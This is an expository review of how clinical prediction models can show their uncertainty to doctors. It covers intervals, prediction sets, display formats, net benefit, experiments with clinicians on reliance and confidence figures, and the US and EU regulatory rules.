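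Riley and colleagues recommend that models indicate their uncertainty even when a single estimate guides the decision, because the interval shows how strong the evidence behind the estimate is. A model built from 500 patients put one patient's risk of dying after a heart attack at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Some patients want this information too. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects bone, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival. The member thought that knowing the uncertainty might have led to different treatment, but accepted that some people would see no point in knowing it if only one treatment was available.

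Accounting for uncertainty can also change the best estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over resampled versions of the model is 4.7%. The average is the better estimate, so he should decline the biopsy. This is a reason to calculate the uncertainty but not necessarily to display it, since software could do the averaging and show only the 4.7%.

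In the textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models* (2021), Gerds and Kattan argue that intervals around predicted probabilities are of limited use, mainly because of how people interpret them. A 30% risk already expresses uncertainty, and an interval from 15% to 45% adds uncertainty about the 30%, which is hard to explain in a short consultation. Riley and colleagues accept that an interval may often be an unnecessary complication and don't recommend showing one to every patient.

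An interval can also be much too narrow. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them to the same 100 patients. They created 594 versions by varying the statistical method, how tumours were measured and recorded, and the hospital that supplied the data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each version on 100 random samples of simulated patients who resembled real ones.

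With samples of 10,000 patients and a single version of the model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. An ordinary interval describes this kind of variation. Across all 594 versions, the span was 39 points, although the models separated malignant from benign tumours very well on average (AUC above 0.9). At a threshold of 10%, about 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a typical patient, compared with 1% when only the sample varied.

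The 39 points probably overstate the doubt about any particular model, because a doctor in Leuven has good reason to prefer a model built by a sound method from Leuven patients to one built in Rome. Barreñada and colleagues, however, think their figures are more likely to be too low, partly because every version used the same six predictors. Either way, a doctor who sees a 4-point interval should treat it as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

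Barreñada and colleagues argue that such a model is still worth using if it improves patients' results on average, even if an equally good model would recommend treatment for different patients. But doctors who look only at the point estimate cannot ignore instability altogether. Riley and Collins (2023) found in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* that instability ultimately appears as miscalibration in new data, and a threshold is a poor guide if the probabilities are wrong.

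Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, propose replacing the interval with the number of similar patients who effectively support the prediction. They calculate it as *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the variance of the estimated risk *p*. For the two heart patients described by Kompa and colleagues, it is about 43 for the estimate of 55% and about 10 for the estimate of 65%. A doctor may find "ten similar patients" easier to understand than a standard deviation of 15.3 points. However, the number reflects only sampling uncertainty, and it depends on the model being right about which patients are similar.

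An interval is most clearly useful when the doctor has an estimate of her own. Suppose she estimates from experience that a patient's risk is 10%, and the model predicts 24%. If the model's interval runs from 8% to 58%, she should stay closer to her own figure than if it ran from 21% to 27%. Even if she bases her decision only on her best estimate, the interval matters because it affects what that estimate is.

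### Adding evidence that the model lacks

A doctor may also have a specific piece of evidence, such as a symptom or a family history. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* advises doctors to supplement a model's estimate with their judgement and with evidence of additional risk factors, and Bayes' rule shows how to do so. A 30% risk corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that triples the odds of disease raises them to 9 to 7, a probability of 9/16, or 56%.

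This is correct only if the finding is independent of the model's inputs among both sick and healthy patients. If the model has already used the finding, the probability stays at 30%, and tripling the odds would count the same evidence twice. If the finding partly overlaps with the model's inputs, the probability is usually between 30% and 56%.

With a threshold of 20%, the doctor would treat this patient in any case. Double counting is more dangerous when the model gives a risk of 10%. Tripling the odds raises the risk to 25%, so the doctor should treat the patient only if the model has not already used the finding.

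The doctor often can't tell whether the model has already used a finding. The screen may not list the model's inputs, and even a full list may not be enough, because a model can pick up a finding indirectly. A model without a field for breathlessness may still have the patient's prescription for a heart-failure drug, and a neural network may detect signs of heart failure in a chest X-ray. The factor of three is also uncertain, because it usually comes from studies of patients in general, whereas the doctor needs to know how much the finding matters among patients to whom the model gives the same risk.

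The general problem, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, is that a calibrated model is right on average about patients to whom it gives the same probability, but not necessarily about those who are also alike in what the doctor knows about them. In the extreme case, the doctor's information settles the diagnosis and the model's inputs are worthless, so she would do badly if she followed the model. But if she knows nothing that the model lacks, she will usually do best by following it. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which people with no additional information tended to do worse than statistical models.

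A hospital could combine a doctor's estimate with a model's without working out which evidence overlaps. Hullman and colleagues suggest calibrating predictions to both the human's judgement and the model's. The hospital would record each doctor's estimate before she saw the model's, then check the patients' outcomes. If half of the patients given 60% by the doctor and 30% by the model turned out to have the disease, the best estimate for the next such patient would be 50%. This would require many patients with known outcomes, and the hospital would have to repeat the exercise after changing the model.

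### What can a doctor do with a list?

A prediction set leaves out the probabilities that the doctor needs to apply a threshold. With the 18% cutoff from the skin-lesion example, a patient with probabilities of 75% for melanoma, 22% for naevus and 3% for keratosis gets the list {melanoma, naevus}. A patient with 22% for melanoma and 75% for naevus gets the same list. If a melanoma treatment had a threshold of 50%, only the first patient should receive it, but the doctor couldn't tell the two patients apart from their lists.

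Hullman and colleagues argue that a doctor who wants the best average result has no single best way to use a list of diagnoses. She could use it to check the diagnosis she already had in mind, choose at random among its members, or combine it with her own probabilities. Suppose she gives three diagnoses probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees a list with 95% coverage that contains only the last two. She might divide 95% between them in proportion to her original probabilities, which gives about 63% and 32%, and leave 5% for the diagnosis missing from the list. But 95% is an average over all lists, and lists with these two members may contain the correct diagnosis much less often.

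A doctor could calculate the probabilities properly if they knew how often each diagnosis had proved right for each possible list. But with seven diagnoses there are 128 possible lists, including the empty one, and many would be too rare to learn from.

Kiyani and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues summarise, show that lists suit decision-makers who want to guard against the worst case. If such a doctor knows only the list and its coverage, her best strategy is to choose the action whose worst result across the listed diagnoses is least bad. Suppose leaving a melanoma untreated loses 4 units and removing a harmless naevus loses 1. Given the list {melanoma, naevus}, she should remove the mole, whatever the percentages. Hullman and colleagues accept that this degree of caution may be reasonable in some medical decisions.

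With the corrected lists for intensive care patients from You and colleagues, however, a doctor who prepared for the worst outcome on every list would treat nearly two-thirds of her patients as if they were going to die. This strategy also does not protect against an outcome missing from the list. Before the correction, death was missing from the lists of most patients who died.

A list may help more with choosing the next test than with choosing a treatment. If it contains melanoma and naevus, the doctor can order a biopsy to tell them apart. Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A list can also save time by letting a doctor with a few minutes for each patient concentrate on a handful of possibilities.

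### Why is accuracy a poor measure of a decision?

Researchers usually judge clinicians' decisions by accuracy. Like the definitions of overreliance and underreliance, this measure can count a sensible decision as a mistake. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor diagnoses melanoma because it is the most likely explanation of what she sees in a photograph, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, although missing a melanoma is usually much worse than investigating a harmless rash.

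Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic, 50 with a 10% risk of disease and 50 with a 50% risk. On average, a doctor who treats nobody will be right about 70 patients, the ones who are healthy. A doctor who treats only the patients at 50% risk will also be right about 70 on average, because she correctly treats 25 and correctly leaves 45 untreated. With the gains and losses used above, treating nobody gains nothing, and treating the 50 high-risk patients gains 25 × 4 − 25 × 1 = 75 units. Treating everybody gains 50 units, although it is right for only 30 patients.

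*Net benefit* is a measure that takes these differences into account. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines it as

(true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *P*ₜ / (1 − *P*ₜ)

where *n* is the number of patients and *P*ₜ is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 20%, each needless treatment cancels out a quarter of a correct one. Treating the 50 high-risk patients has a net benefit of 0.1875 per patient, treating everybody 0.125 and treating nobody 0. These are the same gains as before, divided by the 4 units that a sick patient gains from treatment. Net benefit still depends on outcomes, but luck tends to even out over many patients.

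Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing decisions with the best possible decisions given the same information. If the clinic's doctors knew only that the average risk was 30%, their best choice would be to treat everybody, for an average gain of 0.50 per patient. A model that separated the two groups would let them reach at most 0.75, an improvement of 0.25. If doctors who saw its predictions averaged 0.60, they would have achieved 40% of that improvement. If they gained nothing from a model that could add only 0.01, the main problem would be the model.

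## How can uncertainty be shown on the screen?

Designers can present the same model output in many ways, and each leaves something out. The table's example is the patient whose photograph a skin-lesion model scored as 70% melanoma, 20% naevus and 10% keratosis. The other figures are made up.

| Format | What the doctor might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Melanoma: 70%" | How stable the 70% is, and which diagnoses make up the other 30% |
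| Category | "High risk", or a red label | Whether the risk is just above the cut-off or far above it |
| Interval | "Melanoma: 70% (50% to 85%)" | Whether risks near the middle are likelier than risks near the ends |
| Distribution | A curve showing how often resampled models gave each risk | Mistakes that all the resampled models share |
| List | "Melanoma or naevus" | Which of the two is more likely |
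| Map | The photograph with doubtful areas shaded | How doubtful the diagnosis is as a whole |
| Source | "Few lesions of this type in the training data" | How far off the 70% could be |
| Record on similar cases | "Correct in 41 of 50 similar cases" | In what respects the cases were similar |

Developers can combine these formats, as in the pathology software that gave both a percentage and a label of high or low confidence. Few studies compare formats directly, and several of those tested members of the public or loan officers rather than clinicians.

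### Percentages for every diagnosis

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 raters from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or trainee dermatologists, to diagnose photographs of pigmented skin lesions. The raters chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. Three kinds came from the same neural network: a percentage for each of the seven diagnoses, a single percentage for the chance that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar photographs with known diagnoses. The fourth kind showed how often people in an earlier study had chosen each diagnosis.

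The raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's percentages for all seven diagnoses. The percentages from the earlier study also improved accuracy, but the malignancy percentage and the similar photographs did not. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar photographs, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven percentages, and they enlarged fewer of the photographs as the test went on.

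The malignancy percentage was badly suited to this task. Three of the seven diagnoses were malignant, and a figure of 84% for malignancy can't help a rater tell a melanoma from another skin cancer. But a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy needs to compare the probability of malignancy with her decision threshold, and to get that probability from the seven percentages, she would have to add up three of them. Tschandl and colleagues accept that the single figure may be useful for such a decision.

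The raters who at first disagreed with the network were more likely to switch to its preferred diagnosis when that diagnosis had a much higher percentage than their own. They usually kept their own diagnosis only if the network ranked it second or third. But no group saw the network's preferred diagnosis alone, so we can't tell how much of the 13-point gain came from the percentages and how much from learning the network's answer.

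The percentages helped experts only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, which the researchers judged by how long the experts took to answer. When experts were confident, the percentages made almost no difference (a change of −0.7 points), and Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the network. This is reasonable if the network is about as good as the one in the study, but experts probably answer quickly when a lesion looks typical, and a dangerous lesion can look typical too.

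In a smaller test, dermatologists used the seven percentages to reconsider suspicious lesions they had already managed in person. They did not know that the patients were their own. They switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and the researchers found no increase in malignant lesions that switched the same way. Percentages may affect treatment as well as diagnosis, but no group reconsidered the lesions without them, and a second look alone might have changed some decisions.

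*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a later study that used the same format with a newer model. When 41 clinicians saw a percentage for each of seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The least skilled gained 17 points and the most skilled 6. The model alone was right in 81% of cases, so the clinicians as a group would have done just as well by always accepting the diagnosis it ranked highest. The percentages did not help them catch enough of the model's mistakes to outperform it.

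### When the percentages mislead

Tschandl and colleagues also tested faulty advice by taking images the network had classified correctly and rearranging its percentages so that a random wrong diagnosis came out on top. The median change among 155 raters was a gain of 9.5 points with the normal percentages and a loss of 6.3 points with the faulty ones. Raters at every level of experience did worse.

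A rater who accepted every faulty answer would have got all of these images wrong, so most raters must have kept many of their own correct diagnoses. But the display gave them no reason to suspect an error, because a wrong diagnosis could appear with the 90% that the network had given the true one. The experiment imitates a system that assigns unjustifiably high probabilities to wrong answers, as can happen with patients unlike those in its training data. It doesn't show what raters would do with a wrong answer shown at a well-calibrated probability of 40%.

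Percentages can also mislead by being too cautious, and in one experiment this had a benefit. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged from images how likely white blood cells were to be blasts, immature cells that in large numbers are a sign of cancer. They practised with a network that classified 94% of the images correctly, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the network's original percentages, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated percentages, many of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the network's answers.

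Only the first group became better calibrated. The root-mean-square gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices were much too confident at the start, with almost half of their answers either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, and they seem mainly to have learned from the cautious display to give less extreme answers.

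Showing cautious percentages might be a good way to train overconfident students, but that is a poor reason to show them in a clinic. Suppose a model displays a 60% chance of disease for a group of patients, 90% of whom have it. A doctor who treats only when the chance is at least 75% would leave them all untreated. Training that lowers confidence could also harm a clinician who is already too hesitant.

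### Categories

A category is quick to read, and the designer can place the cut-off at the decision threshold. In a randomised experiment by Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions when they saw an AI risk score reduced to a coarser signal, with the cut-off at a threshold derived from theory, than when they saw the full score or had no AI. Extra detail can do harm if people react to differences that shouldn't affect the decision, such as 62% versus 68%.

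A fixed category is harder to use in medicine, partly because patients have different thresholds. If software labels a 15% risk of aggressive prostate cancer as "high", the label suits a man who wants a biopsy at 5% but misleads a man who wants one only at 25%. Hoong also used a statistical model to adapt the signal to each loan officer, but medical software would have to adapt it to each patient.

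Doctors often have evidence that the model lacks, and they can't properly combine it with a prediction shown only as a label. Suppose the threshold for treatment is 20%, and two patients with risks of 22% and 90% are both labelled "high risk". The doctor then learns something about each patient that the model did not use, and it reduces the odds of disease to a third of what they were. The first patient's risk falls to about 9% and the second's to 75%, so she should treat only the second. From the label alone, she couldn't tell them apart. Verbal categories such as "likely" have the further problem that two doctors can take the same word to mean different percentages.

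A category can also compare the patient with other patients. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested such a comparison with 51 oncologists. Each oncologist read descriptions of three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer and estimated how many months each patient would live. They also decided whether to refer each patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms, and whether to discuss advance care planning, in which patients say what treatment they would want later. They then read a one-sentence prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

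The sentence gave a range of months, such as 18 to 24, a comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis", or both. Each oncologist saw all three versions, each for a different patient. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of a figure from a published prognostic index, which they had adjusted for recent improvements in treatment. Before the oncologists saw a prediction, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate. Afterwards, 82.3% were accurate with the range alone, 56.8% with the comparison alone and 88.2% with both.

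The range had a large advantage in this test because the researchers had centred it on the figure they counted as correct. An oncologist who copied any number from the range would have been accurate, while "a poor prognosis" gave no number of months to copy. The result shows that oncologists will move their estimates towards a number from an algorithm. It does not show that they will recognise a wrong number, because the algorithm's number was always right in this test.

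The meaning of the range was also unclear. The index gave the patient with the range of 18 to 24 months a median survival of 21 months. If such patients had the same risk of dying every month, only about 10% would die between 18 and 24 months, while about 45% would die earlier and 45% would live longer. A doctor or patient could easily read "18 to 24 months" as a forecast of when this patient will die.

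More accurate estimates had almost no effect on the decisions. Before they saw a prediction, the oncologists recommended care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterward, these rates changed by only 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points, or about two answers and one answer out of 153. The estimate did seem to matter to the oncologists, who recommended palliative care for 94.1% of patients with a poor prognosis and 43.1% of those with a good one, even though guidelines recommend both care planning and palliative care for everyone with cancer this advanced. Perhaps the predictions rarely changed an estimate enough to change the decision. The oncologists had also just committed themselves to an answer about the same patient.

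### Intervals and distributions

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses. The system uses motion and door sensors in older people's homes to predict each day whether a resident has a urinary infection. The nurses saw plots of a single prediction, a wide interval and a narrow interval, and rated six statements about each, including that they could trust the information and that it could influence their decisions. Opinions of the single prediction were mixed. Most nurses disliked the wide interval, which covered 60 percentage points on average, and most liked the narrow one, which covered 20.

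The formula for the narrow interval, however, does not measure how uncertain the model is about a patient. If the predicted probability is at least 50%, the software draws an interval around 75%, and if it is lower, the interval goes around 25%. The width depends only on the calibration data, so it is the same for every patient. A patient with a predicted probability of 51% and one with 99% would therefore get the same picture. (The article also reports that the system answered "I don't know" on 22% of days. The formula would not produce this with such narrow intervals, so the software may have worked differently.)

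This formula also fails to provide the promised 90% coverage. An interval counts as correct if it contains 75% for a resident with an infection, or 25% for a resident without one. An interval of 20 points around 75% cannot contain 25%, so it is correct only when the model's prediction is on the correct side of 50%. The underlying model's predictions were on the correct side about 69% of the time.

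One nurse wanted the marker to sit at the far left or right when the system was completely certain. Ugwu and colleagues take this as support for their goal of clear, well-calibrated intervals, but their formula never puts the marker at either end. Another nurse would have been more inclined to use the system for diagnosis if the range had been narrower. That wish is understandable but dangerous, because a developer can always draw a narrower range and a nurse can't tell from the plot whether it is justified. The survey measured only opinions, so nobody knows which plot would have led to better care.

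Even a correct interval can hide how the risk is distributed within it. A patient whose risk is either 10% or 50% could have the same interval as one whose risk is equally likely to be anywhere between those figures. A plot of the distribution would show two peaks for the first patient, and the doctor could then ask what distinguishes the two possibilities. The extra detail takes longer to read, and people do not always use it. Kale and colleagues found that a picture that emphasises the average can lead viewers to discount the uncertainty around it.

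Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, cite that finding and saw something similar among clinicians. They interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model, not yet in use, that continuously estimates the probability of cardiac arrest within the next ten minutes. The clinicians looked at three rough sketches of this risk over time. One surrounded the risk with an error band, another used size to emphasise moments of low uncertainty, and the third used colour to emphasise moments of high uncertainty.

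All five preferred the band at first because it showed both the value and the error. But when they used it to discuss what they would do for a patient, they talked mainly about the risk. With the sketch that used size, all five talked about how the risk and its uncertainty were related, although two found the sketch unintuitive. All five distrusted the colour version because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. Designers who only ask clinicians which display they like may therefore choose one that clinicians read without thinking much about the uncertainty.

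### Lists

A longer *prediction set* indicates more uncertainty. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from this. Their main experiment recruited 450 people from the general population through the online platform Prolific. None of the tasks was medical. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

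For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a prediction set, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, depending on the task. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what it was. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of three. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Neither kind of list consistently made them faster.

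Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer, but this result is harder to interpret because a one-answer list also leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the benefit to both the shorter lists and the information about uncertainty, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. It also had no group that saw only the model's best answer. That answer was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, so participants would have done better by always accepting it than they did with either kind of list.

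Participants chose an answer from the prediction set about as often as it contained the right one. In the emotion task, both figures were 92%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the set may help people see when they can trust it. The matching figures alone are weak evidence of this. Appropriate reliance would mean choosing an answer outside the set specifically when the set was wrong, but someone who did so in a random 8% of cases would produce the same figure. That person would lose accuracy, because the set would have contained the right answer in most of those cases.

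Prediction sets also made people less accurate on some objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries. A similar problem could arise in medicine, because the prediction sets for some skin lesions contained the correct diagnosis much less often than average. A dermatologist might notice that a rare diagnosis was missing, because she knows far more about skin than the participants knew about the model's weaknesses, or she might trust the set because it came with a figure of 90%. An experiment with the general public can't show which is more likely.

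### Maps over an image

Uncertainty maps and attention maps can look almost identical on a screen. An uncertainty map marks the parts of an image where the model's prediction is uncertain, such as the edge of a tumour that fades into healthy tissue. An attention map marks the parts that most influenced the model's answer, even if the model gave that answer a probability of 99%. A doctor who mistakes an attention map for an uncertainty map could take the evidence for a diagnosis as a sign of doubt about it.

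Tschandl and colleagues used attention maps to help medical students diagnose actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. The maps showed that the network relied more on the skin around the lesion for this diagnosis than for others. That skin is always sun-damaged in these patients, but doctors tend to look only at the lesion. After the researchers taught the students to check the surrounding skin, the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

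The map was useful here because it revealed a general rule that doctors could learn and check. It did not show whether the network was right about a particular patient. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, the maps for false reports of a collapsed lung looked the same as most maps for correct ones.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The critical-care clinicians interviewed by Harrigan and colleagues cared less about how uncertain a prediction was than about why it was uncertain. All five said they would reassess a child whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the prediction. That makes sense because looking at the child takes little time and does no harm, so even a very small risk justifies it, and the width of the error band would rarely change the decision.

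Knowing why a prediction was uncertain could change what the clinicians did next. All five wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk or its uncertainty. They were used to gaps in the data, and four said they gave a model's output less weight when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off. A message such as "Oxygen sensor disconnected for six minutes" gives a nurse something to fix, unlike a wider uncertainty band. The idea is promising but not established, because the study involved only five clinicians from one hospital, who were discussing sketches rather than treating patients.

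Harrigan and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy model has high uncertainty when the clinician does. Clinicians would probably find such a model reassuring, but its warnings would add little to what they already knew. A warning is most valuable when a clinician feels sure and is wrong. She is also more likely to dismiss it then, which is a good reason to tell her what caused it.

Software can easily report that a measurement is missing. Other causes of uncertainty are harder to identify, because current methods can't reliably separate *aleatoric* from *epistemic* uncertainty in classification. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes an alternative, distinguishing a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, that may suit clinicians better. A screen could show "few similar patients" in one case and "similar patients had different diagnoses"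 in the other. Researchers have hardly explored this approach for signals such as heart and brain recordings.

### The system's record on similar cases

A hospital could also display how often a model was right about earlier patients like the present one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends this for physicians and describes an experiment with 272 participants and five conditions. Showing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better.

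The participants were almost certainly not physicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the original experiment. It reports the same number of participants, and all four of its researchers also worked on the later article. The participants were American adults from Prolific, who used a person's details from a census survey to guess whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because it requires no expert knowledge.

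One group had no AI and another saw only its predictions. A third group also learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. The fourth saw a confidence score with each prediction, and the fifth saw the AI's accuracy for similar people along with the overall 80%. The researchers defined "similar" by training a simple second model, a decision tree, to predict from a person's details whether the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about people in the same subgroup.

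The overall figure unsurprisingly failed to help, since it can't show which predictions to reject. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could estimate the AI's accuracy themselves.

The two articles seem to disagree about whether showing the AI's overall accuracy helps. Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved results "compared to having no feedback". Wang reports that showing overall accuracy made no difference. Both could be true if people who saw the overall accuracy did better than those without any AI, but no better than those who saw only its predictions. Comparisons with the group without AI are also less reliable, because that group took part in a separate batch, while the researchers randomly assigned people to the other four groups.

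The claim about confident mistakes is more puzzling. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the main task. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the AI's confidence score and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80% for half of them, a useful warning, and both above 80% for the other half. If this is the same experiment, accuracy on similar people was misleading in the cases where Wang finds it most valuable. It may still have helped because it was less extreme than the confidence score, or because it made participants more careful in general. Chance could also have played a part, since each participant saw about four such cases and each group had about 50 participants.

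The record for a given patient would depend on how many similar cases the hospital had. If a model was right for 9 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 of 100, the range narrows to between about 82% and 95%. Patients with rare conditions would have the shortest records, although doctors often most need to know how reliable the model is for these patients. A broader definition of "similar" would include more cases but make them less relevant.

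### What must the screen show by law?

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The exemption does not require a measure of uncertainty for each patient. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA's guidance on decision support explains the agency's interpretation of the exemption but is not legally binding.

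The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats the AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. Neither article expressly requires a figure for the system's uncertainty about an individual patient. A manufacturer could state the overall accuracy in a manual, but such a figure did not help the participants in the experiment Wang describes. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

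## Do clinicians decide better when they see the model's confidence?

Very few experiments have tested whether clinicians decide better when they see a model's confidence. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025. Only two examined the effect of conveying how certain the AI was, while 34 examined clinicians' expertise and 19 examined explanations. In both studies on certainty, the researchers invented the confidence figures, and a high figure did not mean that the AI was more likely to be right. Other experiments have shown clinicians a model's real uncertainty estimates, but one measured trust and speed without checking the clinicians' decisions, and another had no comparison group.

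### Invented confidence figures

In *SPICED-ACS* (2019), Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff to decide whether each of 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs) showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Twelve showed a STEMI, 12 were normal, and 12 were borderline, with abnormalities that did not meet the criteria. Most ECGs carried a "certainty index for a STEMI", which was low (0% to 20%), medium (30% to 60%) or high (80% to 100%). The researchers generated the exact figure at random within each range. The other ECGs had no index and served as controls.

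Knoery and colleagues report that the index made correct readings more likely, with an odds ratio of 1.063, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this conclusion. But the counts in the Knoery article show that correct readings were less common with the index. Clinicians were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with an index (73.7%) and in 574 of 727 without one (79.0%), which gives an odds ratio of about 0.75. The separate odds ratios for the three index levels fit these counts, implying an accuracy of about 81% with a low index, 75% with a medium one and 65% with a high one. The published 1.063 may be a ratio of the two accuracies with the groups swapped, because 79.0 divided by 73.7 is 1.07 and the reported confidence interval is much too narrow for an odds ratio from this many readings.

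We can't yet conclude that the index did harm, because the study seems to have compared different ECGs at each index level. The number of readings at each level is almost exactly a multiple of 91, which corresponds to 8 ECGs with no index, 9 with a low one, 10 with a medium one and 9 with a high one. This suggests that all 91 clinicians saw a given ECG with the same level of index. If the nine ECGs with a high index were difficult, clinicians would have done badly on them even without the index.

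Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low index creates doubt, so clinicians look more carefully. They did not measure how long anyone looked, and accuracy with a low index was not clearly better than with none. A "certainty index for a STEMI" of 10% can also mean that the computer is fairly sure there is no STEMI, and the researchers counted a low index as correct for ECGs without a STEMI. Two-thirds of the ECGs showed no STEMI. If the levels were spread evenly across the ECGs, a low index was right about twice as often as it was wrong, and a high index did the reverse. Clinicians who shifted their judgement towards the index would then have done better with a low index than with a high one, without looking any more carefully.

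Accuracy was about the same whether the index was correct or incorrect (odds ratio 1.028), which seems to contradict this explanation. However, borderline ECGs with a high index do not appear in the definitions of "correct" and "incorrect", so the comparison probably excluded them. A misleading index might do the most harm on those ECGs, because a clinician who is already unsure has little reason to doubt it.

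The other study that Jackson and colleagues counted is a chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight X-rays, saw a simulated AI assistant's suggestion for each, and then gave a diagnosis. Six of the eight suggestions (75%) were correct. Each came with a confidence figure that the researchers drew at random from between 65% and 94%, so a wrong suggestion was as likely as a correct one to carry 90%. The figures averaged about 80%, close to the AI's actual accuracy, so they were fairly well calibrated overall, but they could not help physicians tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

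The physicians were right in 88.7% of readings when the AI's advice was correct and in 24.9% when it was wrong. One X-ray, for example, showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. When the AI suggested this diagnosis, 160 of 165 physicians gave it. When the AI suggested a harmless-sounding thickening of the lung's lining, only 12 of 53 diagnosed the dislocation. Every suggestion came with a confidence figure, so the experiment cannot show whether the physicians would have done better or worse without one.

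The experiment suggests that a confidence figure can interact with the explanation shown beside it. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, the boxes led to higher accuracy (92.8% against 85.3%). This advantage appeared only at a stated confidence of at least 80% for non-radiologists, and only below 80% for radiologists. Every physician saw an explanation, so the result for radiologists was a benefit of one kind over another, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as a benefit of explanations. The researchers had also drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical comparison images when the confidence was high, so either the number or the picture could have made the difference.

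The physicians were slightly more confident in their final diagnosis after correct advice than after wrong advice, but the model's displayed confidence made no clear difference to how sure they felt. They could apparently tell good advice from bad partly by looking at the X-ray, but when the advice was wrong, they still gave the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time.

### Combining a probability with one's own judgement

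Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists a model's actual predictions as probabilities. They also varied whether the radiologists had contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

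Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that also found no improvement when radiologists had AI help with chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues analysed data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so their finding is not independent confirmation.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes by radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings. A radiologist's reading and an AI's prediction from the same X-ray rely on much of the same evidence, so the radiologists counted some of it twice.

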